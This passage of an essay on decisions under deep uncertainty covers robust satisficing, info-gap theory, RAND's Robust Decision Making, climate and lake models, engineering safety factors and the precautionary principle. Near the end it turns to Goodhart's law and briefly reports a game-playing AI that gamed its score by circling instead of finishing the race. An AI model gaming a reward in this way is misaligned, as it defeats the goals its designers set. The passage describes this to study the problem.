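A higher requirement leaves less room for error. The preferred option changes from B to A when the requirement rises past about 9.3, so someone using this rule can't choose between them until she knows her requirement.

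The margins in earlier sections are measures of robustness in this sense. With her 50-point margin, for example, the buyer can be wrong about the mean of the true values by up to 50 points before the asset is worth less than its price on average. Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, works out the robustness of a beam that is fixed to a wall at one end and carries an uncertain load. If the beam can withstand k times the stress that the estimated load would cause, his formulas give

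robustness = (k − 1) × estimated load

A safety factor of 2 therefore protects the beam as long as the load is no more than 100% above the estimate.

Any option has zero robustness when the requirement equals its own estimated result, as A does at 12 and B does at 10. Ben-Haim's conclusion that a designer who optimizes performance minimizes robustness is true only in this limited sense. In his example, a straight taper gives the beam the lowest stress for its weight and is also the most robust shape at any stress limit. The designer gains robustness by making the beam heavier or accepting more stress, and has no reason to change its shape. The option with the best estimate is the wrong choice only if another option overtakes it in robustness at the required level, as B overtakes A.

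### How it differs from maxmin

Critics have called robust satisficing a maxmin rule under another name. Ben-Haim replies in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* that an observer can always describe a choice made under one rule as a choice made under the other, but the two rules require different information. A maxmin user must specify how large the errors could be, while a robust satisficer must specify what result she needs.

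Maxmin and robust satisficing can also disagree. Suppose two people both expect errors of up to 1, so that A yields 8 at worst and B yields 9. The one using maxmin chooses B, but the one using robust satisficing chooses A if she needs 11, because B falls short even if the estimates are exactly right. An animal that will starve tonight unless it finds 11 units of food should also choose A. Robust satisficing is therefore not always the more cautious rule, since a demanding requirement can lead someone to choose the option with the worse worst case.

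Ben-Haim's reply is convincing when something outside the calculation sets the requirement, such as a debt payment or a building code. An investor who just wants to do well must set the requirement herself. Her choice between A and B then depends on whether she sets it at 9 or 9.5, and she may find that number as hard to justify as a limit on her errors.

### Better odds without probabilities

The main argument for the rule is that it can raise the chance of success even if nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose the same unknown error x affects both options, so that A yields 12 − 4x and B yields 10 − x. If the requirement is 8, A succeeds when x is at most 1 and B when x is at most 2. B succeeds whenever A does, so its chance of success is at least as high whatever the distribution of x.

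Ben-Haim generalizes this in his proxy theorems, which give conditions under which the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. The main theorem requires the outcome to depend on a single uncertain number and only get worse as that number moves in one direction. The ranges of error that the decision-maker considers must also match the true probabilities in a way he calls coherence. Coherence is guaranteed when neither the ranges nor the probabilities depend on which option she picks.

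Coherence can fail when the options face different errors. Suppose both errors follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and 4 for B. B can still bear an error of 2 and A only 1, but A now succeeds about 98% of the time and B only 69%. She could correct the ranking by dividing the error each option can bear by its standard deviation, which gives A a robustness of 2 and B a robustness of 0.5. But to do that she has to know how the two standard deviations compare, which is information about probability.

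Ben-Haim acknowledges that a more robust choice isn't always more likely to succeed, and cites work showing that a proxy theorem needs very strict conditions. He argues that many important decisions still meet them. For example, an investor who owns many risky assets but cares only about their combined payoff faces a single uncertain number.

Ben-Haim argues that animals and firms survive more often when their ranges are coherent with the unknown probabilities, so competition favors them even if they don't know their ranges are coherent. This might explain how animals forage, but it gives a person little help in judging whether her own ranges are coherent when she is making a single decision with no record of similar ones.

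### Errors near the estimate and far from it

A more serious objection, from the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, is that info-gap theory is meant for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little better than a guess, yet it measures robustness outward from that estimate only until the option first fails. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), he calls this a "radius of stability", which measures how an option performs near one point and may reveal little about how it performs elsewhere.

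Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the estimate is 20. Plan C works if the true value is between 10 and 30, and plan D works if it is between 15 and 100. C tolerates an error of up to 10 in either direction, and D only 5, so C ranks higher under info-gap theory. But D works over 85% of the range, compared with 20% for C. If the estimate is a wild guess, D looks like the better plan.

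Ben-Haim points out in a 2005 chapter that h has no upper limit, so the analysis is not a worst-case analysis in the ordinary sense. This answers the complaint that the analyst has to fix a neighborhood in advance. But plan D still gets no credit for succeeding at every value from 30 to 100, because it fails at 14.

The objection can't arise if results only get worse in one direction, as the main proxy theorem requires, because each option then works up to some limit, and the option with the higher limit works wherever the other does. The objection is also unconvincing if the estimate is reasonably good. For example, if the true value follows a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of 5, C succeeds about 95% of the time and D about 84%.

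Some users of info-gap theory have added an assumption of this kind. Jim Hall and a co-author wrote in 2009 that values become less likely as they move away from the estimate. Sniedovich replies that this assumption is not part of the theory, which is supposed to work without likelihoods, and that a user who can make it is not facing the severe uncertainty the theory was built for. He seems right. Plan C is a sensible choice if values near the estimate are more likely, which is an assumption about probability.

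He also had a practical complaint about a later paper, in which Hall and several co-authors applied info-gap theory to a climate model with only 2,662 possible states of the world. He wrote that they could easily have checked every state instead of only those near an estimate.

### Checking a whole range of futures

Robust Decision Making, developed at the American research organization RAND around 2000, checks futures far from any estimate. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) contrast it with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. Analysts build a computer model and list some strategies. They run each strategy through many plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, use what they learn to design better strategies, and repeat the process.

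Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application, published in 2000, in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. There were too many plausible sets of values to test them all, so a search program picked 1,611 to represent the full range. Robalino and Lempert varied the five values that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every future. The combination did better than the tax alone if there was at least a moderate chance of serious climate damage and at least a moderate chance that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

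The researchers who developed the method often say that it only helps people think through a decision and doesn't tell them what to choose. But they also recommend strategies that perform reasonably well across a wide range of futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad examine this recommendation as a rule of choice. The rule is appealing because a policy that is best under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Maxmin avoids this danger, but it judges each policy only by the most pessimistic probabilities. It therefore ranks two policies equally if they do equally well in the extreme cases, even if one does much better in the moderate ones.

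### Whether probabilities come back in

To say that one strategy works over a wider range of futures than another, an analyst has to measure each range. Counting the futures in which a strategy is good enough gives each future the same weight, as if all were equally likely. The researchers who introduced robustness into operations research in 1972 noted this about their own measure. It ranks strategies in the same order as expected utility does when all futures have equal probability, an acceptable result is worth 1, and an unacceptable one is worth 0.

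The weights also depend on the scale. Suppose an unknown cost lies between $1 and $100. One plan works if the cost is below $10, and another works if it is above $40. On a linear scale, the first plan covers 9% of the range and the second covers 61%. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling has the same length, the first covers 50% and the second covers 20%. To choose a scale, the analyst has to decide which costs deserve more weight.

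One response is to count probability distributions instead of futures. Each distribution assigns its own probabilities to the futures, and a strategy scores well if its expected result is good enough under a large share of the distributions. But if the weights on the distributions are probabilities, the analyst can combine the distributions into one. Suppose one distribution puts the chance of a flood at 10% and another at 30%, and she thinks each is equally likely to be right. She can then put the chance at 20% and use ordinary expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage made this objection to probabilities about probabilities.

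Mogensen and Thorstad reply that, on one view in philosophy, vague evidence calls for equally vague opinions, and a set of distributions as a whole represents such an opinion. On this view, no single distribution in the set is the correct one, so the weight on a distribution is not the probability that it is correct. They compare the set to a committee in which each distribution has a vote.

They are unsure how persuasive this reply is. Writers on Robust Decision Making often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that one distribution is correct and nobody knows which. The reply also fails when analysts count futures, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen. So the objection seems to hold against the common version of the method. But the hidden weights do little harm if the same strategy wins under any reasonable choice of weights, and no weights are needed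 if one strategy works in every future where its rivals do.

### Why settle for good enough

A person can seek robustness without satisficing. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed the domain criterion, which chooses the option that is best under the largest share of probability distributions. Like robust satisficing, it favors options that do well under many distributions, so a defender of robust satisficing needs a reason to count the distributions under which an option is acceptable rather than those under which it is best.

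Mogensen and Thorstad use voting theory to show a problem with Starr's rule, which they compare to a committee election in which each member votes for a single favorite. Suppose 60% of the members favor a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40% favor a tax alone, so the mix wins. Someone then replaces the mix with two versions that differ only in the size of the subsidy. If the mix's supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%, even though the committee's opinion of the tax hasn't changed.

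Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which voters approve every option they find acceptable. Most voters who accept one version of an option would also accept a similar version, so an option loses few votes when it is divided in two. This matters a lot for policy choices because an analyst can divide almost any policy into as many versions as she likes.

The protection works only if the standard for an acceptable result doesn't depend on which other options are available. Users of Robust Decision Making usually look for small regret, which does depend on them. Adding an option that nobody wants can therefore change which option is chosen, as the delivery planner's third plan showed. For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad recommend an absolute standard, such as a minimum income per person. They add that a climate in which nothing could survive would be a catastrophe even if nobody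 could have prevented it, although every option would then have zero regret.

Their argument favors approval voting over Starr's rule, but they acknowledge that other voting methods may be better than both. One alternative is to average each option's expected result over all the distributions. This method needs no standard, and adding an option doesn't change the other options' averages, but it amounts to giving every distribution the same probability.

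Averaging also accounts for how badly an option fails. Suppose the standard is 8, and one option yields 7.9 under every distribution. Another yields 8 under 51% of them and loses 100 under the rest. Robust satisficing chooses the second. This makes sense if anything below 8 means bankruptcy or death, because the size of the shortfall then hardly matters. If the analyst picked 8 only because it was a convenient round number, she should choose the first option.

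### Polluting a lake with an unknown threshold

These decisions can take decades to show their results, so no track record shows whether robust strategies lead to better outcomes. Researchers instead use simulations, in which they decide what is true and see how each strategy performs.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, simulated a town that gains from polluting a lake but loses much more if the lake turns cloudy. As in Brozovic and Schlenker's model, the lake releases an extra dose of phosphorus once pollution passes a threshold. The town doesn't know where the threshold is but can learn about it as pollution rises. It chooses a starting level of pollution, a maximum yearly increase and an explicit safety margin S. While the lake is clear, the town aims for

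target pollution = (1 − B) × T − b − S × ω

B is the share of phosphorus that stays in the lake each year, T is the estimated threshold, and b and ω are the mean and standard deviation of the natural inflow. In the basic version, B is 0.2, b is 0.1 and ω is 0.04. The town's evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8. If the town fully trusts this evidence, the best value of S is 2.8, which lowers the target from 0.54 to about 0.43. So even the strategy that maximizes expected utility includes a margin, but that margin protects only against natural variation and the uncertainty the town has already described.

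The best strategy starts with pollution of 0.31. If the threshold is really 0.3, this raises the lake's phosphorus level to about 0.44 in the first year. Even if the town then stops polluting, the extra phosphorus keeps the level there, so the lake stays cloudy.

*Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from the university course ENGS 199.20, reran the model and compared this strategy with a very cautious one that starts at 0.01 and has a margin of 5.8.

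| True threshold | Value of the optimal strategy | Value of the cautious strategy | Regret from choosing the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −310.81 | −17.38 | 293.43 |
| 0.9 | 15.24 | 7.27 | 7.98 |

If these were the only two possibilities, the cautious strategy would do better on average whenever the chance of the low threshold exceeded about 2.6%. On the town's evidence, the chance of a threshold below 0.4 is only about 0.2%. A town that trusts its evidence therefore has good reason to pollute, but even a small suspicion that its lake is unlike neighboring lakes should lead it to choose the cautious strategy. These numbers are only illustrative, because the cautious strategy's settings were guessed from a figure and the original results could not be fully reproduced.

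Lempert and Collins compared the strategy with the highest expected utility, the precautionary principle and three approaches to robustness. The first of these three gives up some of the best possible performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, the second, satisficing, aims for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. In their model, all three led to similar strategies, so the choice between satisficing and the other forms of robustness made little difference.

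They concluded that a robust strategy may be better than the optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough strategies to choose from. The second condition matters because a town that can only pollute heavily or not at all may have no compromise available, while one that can start low and expand slowly can learn about its lake before it takes much risk.

Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) study a similar problem in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* and add that the people involved may not agree on a single objective. Some versions of Robust Decision Making therefore also test whether a strategy does reasonably well by several measures of value.

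### Trading average results for better worst cases

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, used a more detailed model. They added a possible shutdown of a major Atlantic ocean current to DICE, an economic model that weighs the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions against the damage from climate change. They took 11 values each for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how fast the economy's carbon use falls, and how much damage a shutdown would do, and let the current be either sensitive or insensitive to warming. This gave 11 × 11 × 11 × 2 = 2,662 equally likely states of the world.

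One of their criteria maximizes expected utility. Another, limited degree of confidence, maximizes

β × (average utility) + (1 − β) × (average utility in the worst 1% of states)

The weight β measures how much the decision-maker trusts the probabilities. The remaining criterion, safety first, sets a fixed minimum, as satisficing does, for average utility in the worst 1% of states. It then maximizes average utility over all states among the options that meet this minimum.

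With full trust in the probabilities, the best policy cut emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100. With no trust in them, it cut emissions by more than 20% in 2015 and about 80% in 2100, and ended emissions around 2135. The limited-confidence and safety-first rules gave nearly the same policies when they struck the same balance between average and worst-case results.

The extra caution reduced average utility fairly little. Average utility stayed between roughly 86 and 89 under all these policies, on a scale where 0 and 100 are the worst and best results without any emissions cuts. The average for the worst 1% varied much more, from 55 under an intermediate policy to above 60 under the most cautious ones. But near the most cautious end, average utility fell sharply for very small improvements in the worst cases. A decision-maker could get most of the protection by choosing a policy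 just before that sharp fall.

The policies also swapped ranks, as options A and B did. The policy with the highest expected utility did best if the climate responded weakly to carbon dioxide and worst if it responded strongly. The strength of that response explained most of the worst cases. The possible shutdown of the ocean current hardly changed the policy that maximized expected utility.

This also affected how much the policies changed with new information. In another set of runs, the decision-maker learned in 2075 whether the current was sensitive to warming. The intermediate policy then cut emissions more if the current was sensitive and less if it wasn't. The most cautious policy hardly changed, because a strong climate response to carbon dioxide would produce the worst cases either way.

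McInerney and colleagues do not say which criterion a government should use, but their results are a good reason to give up a little average utility to improve the worst cases, provided the model is roughly right about those cases. The worst 1% consists of about 27 of the same 2,662 states, which differ in only four of the model's many uncertain quantities. Even someone with no confidence in the model's probabilities still relies on it to describe the worst that could happen, and that description may be too mild if the model leaves out a danger or underestimates the most severe damage.

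## Dangers the model leaves out, and whether a margin is rational

The town in the lake model stayed below its estimated threshold even when it maximized expected utility, because its calculation already allowed for natural variation. Few people object to a gap that comes out of the calculation itself. The usual objection is to a separate margin, added by someone who has already counted every danger. It runs as follows:

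1. A decision-maker can give every uncertainty a probability, even if only a rough one.
2. She has done so, and has included the chance that her own model is wrong.
3. Her utilities reflect what each loss would really cost her.
4. She should therefore take the action with the highest expected utility, and a further margin would count the same doubts twice.

Suppose a bond promises to pay 121 in two years. If the payment were certain, the bond would be worth about 110 at 5% interest, but the buyer discounts it at 10% because the borrower might default, which lowers its value to 100. If she also applies Graham's one-third discount, she will pay only 67, which means demanding a return of about 35% a year. Validea's *Margin of Safety* warns that such a margin counts risk twice. The finance scholar Damodaran (2016) sees the higher discount rate as an adjustment for risk and the margin as protection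 against the investor's own mistakes. He accepts both, provided she recognizes that too much caution has a cost.

Engineers have a version of the same objection. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the ratio of strength to load is uncertain, so no single value of it means much, and that the only rational measure of safety is the probability of failure. Suppose two beams each have a safety factor of 2, meaning that they are on average twice as strong as the load they carry, and that strength and load follow bell curves. If the standard deviations of the first beam's strength and load are each 10% of their average, its chance of failure is about 4 in a million. If they are 30% for the second beam, its chance of failure is about 7%.

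If all the premises hold, an extra margin can only lose value, so anyone who defends one has to reject a premise. The premise about utilities is the easiest to repair. Suppose an engineer could spend 50,000 to lower a footbridge's chance of collapse from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If she counts only the 1 million it would cost to rebuild, the extra strength saves 9,900 on average and isn't worth buying. If she includes deaths and injuries and puts the full cost at 20 million, the extra strength saves 198,000 on average and is worth buying. A margin might have led her to the stronger bridge, but with the right cost she could also have worked out how much strength to add.

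### The casino and the jungle

Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, argues that some dangers have no usable probability. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel can calculate the chance of every result. Someone entering an unexplored jungle knows that it contains tigers and poisonous snakes, but can only guess at the chance of an attack. The jungle probably also contains dangerous species that nobody has heard of. Hansson thinks that decisions about new technologies are mostly like entering the jungle. He calls the habit of treating them like roulette the "tuxedo syndrome", and warns that it gives risk analysts an illusion of control.

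One of Hansson's examples is an accident that happens only if two safety valves fail. If each valve has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 250,000. But poor maintenance or extreme heat could disable both. If one valve failure in ten comes from a shared cause that stops both valves, the chance rises to about 1 in 5,000. An analyst can include the shared causes she thinks of, but Hansson argues that no method will find them all.

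Even familiar hazards can be hard to measure at the extremes. In *Safe Design*, Hansson notes that engineers often have too few measurements to tell whether a material's properties follow a lognormal or a gamma distribution, which have similar shapes. The same problem can arise with loads. If a load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, its 95th percentile is about 136 under the lognormal and 135 under the gamma. But the chance that it exceeds 200 is about 1 in 6,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 29,000 under the gamma, and the chances of exceeding 250 differ by a factor of about 50.

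Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis helps them set priorities and judge what a safety measure achieves, but in most applications it can't give an objective probability of failure. Safety factors are indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability.

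A defender of expected utility can answer that rough probabilities can still be used. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment. The essay argues that they have no alternative when doing nothing also has its dangers.

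Hansson's discussion of unknown dangers partly supports this answer. He imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better and would eventually replace the common one. Even if scientists had settled every specific worry, he thinks it would be reasonable to refuse to release it because of effects nobody had thought of. But people can't refuse everything for that reason. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth into polywater and end life. Polywater doesn't exist, but scientists might never have found that out if they had heeded the warning.

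Hansson therefore proposes four informal tests for taking unknown dangers seriously:

- The uncertainty should be lopsided. A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but so might a decision not to build it, whereas releasing the earthworm is much more uncertain than leaving things alone.
- The danger should come from something new and untested.
- The effects should have no clear limits in space or time.
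- The action should disturb a complex system, such as an ecosystem, that might not recover its balance.

He says that probability calculus can't settle the matter and that these tests only support intuitive judgment. Yet someone who applies the first two tests seems to be judging that one action is more likely than the other to cause unforeseen harm, which is a comparison of probabilities even without numbers.

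If Hansson is right that some dangers can't be given even a rough number, a margin against them doesn't double-count them, because the calculation left them out. This does not show how large the margin should be. The engineer has no expected utility to maximize, so she needs another rule, such as maxmin or one of the non-probabilistic theories listed in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on severe uncertainty. When she chooses a safety factor of 2 over a factor of 20, she still relies on some idea of how large unforeseen loads tend to be.

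### What extra strength can cover

A stronger beam will hold an unexpected load whether it comes from a crowd, a snowfall or a parked truck. The engineer doesn't have to foresee the source, which is the best reason to think that a margin can cover dangers she never listed. But the dangers must all act on the beam in the same way. Hansson notes that a safety factor typically guards against one mechanism of failure, so engineers may use one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the gradual weakening caused by repeated loads.

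Extra strength gives only limited protection against corrosion. Suppose a beam that must carry 10 tonnes can carry 20 when new, and rust removes 0.6 tonnes of capacity a year. The margin is gone in about 17 years. To last 50 years, the beam would have to carry 40 tonnes when new, whereas a coat of paint might have kept the smaller beam sound. The European standard for structural design, BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), gives 50 years as the indicative working life of an ordinary building. It lists protection against corrosion, quality management, inspection and measures against gross human error separately from safety factors. Designers can substitute one of these measures for another only to a limited extent.

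Against unknown kinds of danger, adding a second defense that works differently may be better than strengthening the first. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If something unforeseen destroys the copper, the clay and rock may still hold the waste, whereas a canister twice as thick might just take longer to fail. The *Titanic*'s safety depended too heavily on its watertight compartments, and it carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

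The investor's discount has similar limits. An asset with an estimate of 150 is worth 125 on average, so an investor who pays 100 still breaks even on average if there is a 20% chance that a legal defect makes it worthless. The margin covers that danger even if she never thought of it. If she did think of it, a title search would probably cost less than passing up every asset with an estimate below 150. And if one new law voided all her titles, she would lose everything she paid, however many assets she had bought.

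### When the calculation may be wrong

Hansson asks what a naval engineer should do if analysts show that a new ship is almost certain not to sink, so lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He thinks she should install them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and an error could be disastrous. He also doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the possibility of its own error.

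Someone else can make that correction from the outside, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe X on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. With A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "it is flawed", the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The overall risk then depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed.

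| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

In the top row, Ord and colleagues' own example, the overall risk is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. In the bottom row, the possible flaw makes no difference. If analysts had put the ship's chance of sinking at one in a billion, a thousandfold increase like the one in the top row would lower the cost of lifeboats from $1 billion per life saved to about $1 million, and the engineer could justify installing them by expected utility alone.

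The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. Other errors lie in the model or in the theory behind it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

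Their main example is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, one analysis put the chance that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in the argument was about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in safety arguments based on the Earth's survival, since nobody would be alive on a destroyed planet to observe it. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw the experts had missed was not hiding a larger risk.

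This correction matters only when the calculated risk is very small. If the calculated risk is 10%, a small chance of error hardly changes it. When a calculated probability is very high, the correction lowers it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Someone who had only this model to go on should be much less confident, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that a physicist put the probability of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure is so small that almost all the remaining risk must come from possible errors in the argument.

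Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This is Hansson's test of lopsided uncertainty, stated in terms of probability. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if their method has a 90% chance of being wrong, the risk in their example is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

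Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider, hardly anyone knows what number to use for the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, although the result depends on it. An additional, independent safety argument helps because it leaves less to guess about. If three arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws were fully independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion.

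All of this stays within probability theory, so it challenges only the double-counting argument's premise that the decision-maker has counted everything. Someone who acts on a report's uncorrected figure has good reason to add a margin but, at least on this account, no longer does once they have corrected the figure for possible flaws.

### How engineers and toxicologists set their factors

Structural engineers make some of this correction in advance by applying separate factors to load and strength. In *EN 1990*, these "partial factors" can cover uncertainty in the models of load and resistance as well as ordinary variation.

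Suppose the load on a beam and the beam's strength both follow normal distributions. The load averages 10 tonnes with a standard deviation of 2, so its 95th percentile is 13.3 tonnes. With a load factor of 1.5 and a strength factor of 1.1, the 5th percentile of the beam's strength must be at least 21.9 tonnes. If the standard deviation of strength is 10% of its average, the average must be about 26 tonnes, and the calculated chance of failure is about 1 in 2 million. If both factors were 1, an average strength of about 16 tonnes would be enough, and the calculated chance of failure would be about 1 in 100.

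These odds assume that the design contains no serious mistake. If one design in a thousand contains one, and one in a hundred of those beams collapses, the risk from mistakes alone is 1 in 100,000, more than twenty times the calculated figure. Raising the factors further would reduce the total risk only if the stronger beams could survive the mistakes. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argue that too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk, because the greatest danger to the public comes from gross errors in design or construction.

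Safety factors and probabilities have proved compatible in practice. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design (1969)* proposed a compromise in which engineers set an allowable risk and combine it with a factor for incomplete information. *EN 1990* permits design based directly on probabilities as an alternative to partial factors, and JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) describes both methods and how they relate. A newer edition of the standard, UNI's *FprEN 1990*, still relies primarily on partial factors. A factor chosen to reach a target probability is a shortcut for the probability calculation, so adding another margin for the same variation would count it twice.

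The factor U by which toxicologists divide a harmless animal dose is itself a product of several others:

U = U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M

U_A allows for the difference between animals and humans, and U_H for people who are unusually sensitive. Both are commonly 10, so a dose that was safe for rats is often divided by 100. U_S allows for studies that were too short, U_D for missing studies, and M for anything else that experts think relevant. Multiplying the factors assumes that the unfavorable possibilities occur together.

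Clausen and Cantwell give an invented example in which a safety factor of 10 isn't cautious enough. A chemical causes blindness in rats, and the highest dose with no observed harm is 4 mg per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 10 to allow for the difference between species gives a limit of 0.4 mg for humans. Suppose scientists estimate from statistical studies that the highest harmless dose for rats is between 2 and 7.3 mg, and that humans are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats, each with 95% confidence. The highest harmless dose for humans is then between about 0.15 and 33 mg, with at least 90% confidence. Someone who uses the factor of 10 calls 0.4 mg safe even though the evidence doesn't rule out harm at less than half that dose. The factor would have to be about 26 to reach the bottom of the range. Better knowledge can also require a larger factor, for example if scientists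 discover that humans are much more sensitive than rats.

### Methods for deciding and criteria of what is right

A criterion of rightness determines which action is best, while a decision method is a procedure for choosing one. Many philosophers who accept expected utility treat it as a criterion. A driver who calculated the expected utility of every following distance would endanger herself and others, so following the three-second rule gives her better results by that criterion.

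Clausen and Cantwell conclude that safety factor rules are decision methods, not criteria of rightness. The rules combine rough knowledge about risks with a judgment about how much safety is enough, and people can apply them quickly. They are most useful when someone has to give an answer before the evidence is complete. An engineer can therefore use a factor of 2 while agreeing that the best beam is the one with the highest expected utility. She uses the factor in place of a calculation she can't do reliably, rather than adding a margin to the result of that calculation.

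This also means that a factor must be defended by its results. Clausen and Cantwell suggest that some factors have changed gradually in response to accidents and new research, and may still be sound even when nobody remembers the reasons for them. They compare this to a blindfolded person looking for the highest point in a landscape by feeling which way the ground slopes. She may end up high, but she keeps no record of her route that anyone could check. Clausen and Cantwell leave open how good the statistics must be before they should replace such a factor. A long record is also weak evidence about a danger that has not yet occurred.

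### The precautionary principle

Governments have written similar caution into law. The declaration from the 1992 UN summit in Rio de Janeiro states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A conference at Wingspread a few years later went further, calling for precautionary measures even when science has not fully established cause and effect and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

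Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, argues that this precautionary principle fails as a rule for choosing between actions. In one precise version, if two actions could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, we should prefer the one less likely to do so. This rule would forbid a vaccine that saved a million lives but raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in a billion to 2 in a billion. It would still forbid the vaccine if it saved a hundred million, because the rule doesn't let a large gain outweigh a tiny increase in the risk of disaster. Sprenger cites a proof by Martin Peterson that such rules conflict with basic principles of rational choice, including that moving probability from bad outcomes to good ones can never make an action worse.

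Sprenger also objects that nobody can rule out every harmful effect of a new medicine in advance, so a strict rule would block useful discoveries. He adds that the probabilities of extreme events are often too poorly known to make the comparisons the rule requires. He also mentions the argument that standard decision theory can already allow for risk aversion, which would make a separate principle less necessary.

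Sprenger instead thinks precaution should guide how scientists build and use their models. In his view, a government may treat a hazard as negligible if several models with different structures agree that it is. His example is an influential 1991 analysis by the economist William Nordhaus, which recommended a substantial cut in greenhouse gas emissions, of about a third, only if climate damage would be high. The model left out dangers such as political conflict over water. Sprenger argues that even if it had been the best model available, basing policy on it alone would not have been precautionary. This kind of precaution avoids double counting because it changes what goes into the calculation and adds nothing afterwards. Its weakness is that different models can leave out the same thing, and then their agreement proves little.

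When there is only one model, Sprenger recommends checking whether its advice still holds if its numbers are wrong. In 1987 conservationists compared ways to save the Sumatran rhino. In a simplified version of their analysis, captive breeding had an expected utility of about 0.16, against 0.09 for a new reserve. Policy makers chose captive breeding, with disastrous results. Captive breeding was especially vulnerable to demographic accidents, which the analysis had rated as the most likely hazard. A 2005 study applied info-gap theory and found that captive breeding was the best choice only if the estimates were nearly right, while a new reserve held up better under larger errors. Sprenger acknowledges that info-gap theory checks only errors around the original estimate, which may itself be badly wrong. The case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the new analysis came 18 years later,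 when everyone already knew that captive breeding had failed.

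## When the objective itself is wrong

A buyer who may need cash in an emergency but values assets by their worth in an ordinary year has the wrong objective, even if all her facts are right. Such errors are common because people often can't measure what they want, so they measure a substitute. Funders who want good science count citations, and video sites that want satisfied viewers maximize the time people spend watching. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this idea, now called Goodhart's law, its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

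*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximizing its score. The boat went around in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Requiring a higher score would not have helped, because the circling boat already had a very high one. A margin against this kind of error has to limit how hard the decision-maker pursues the score.

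### How selection finds the errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

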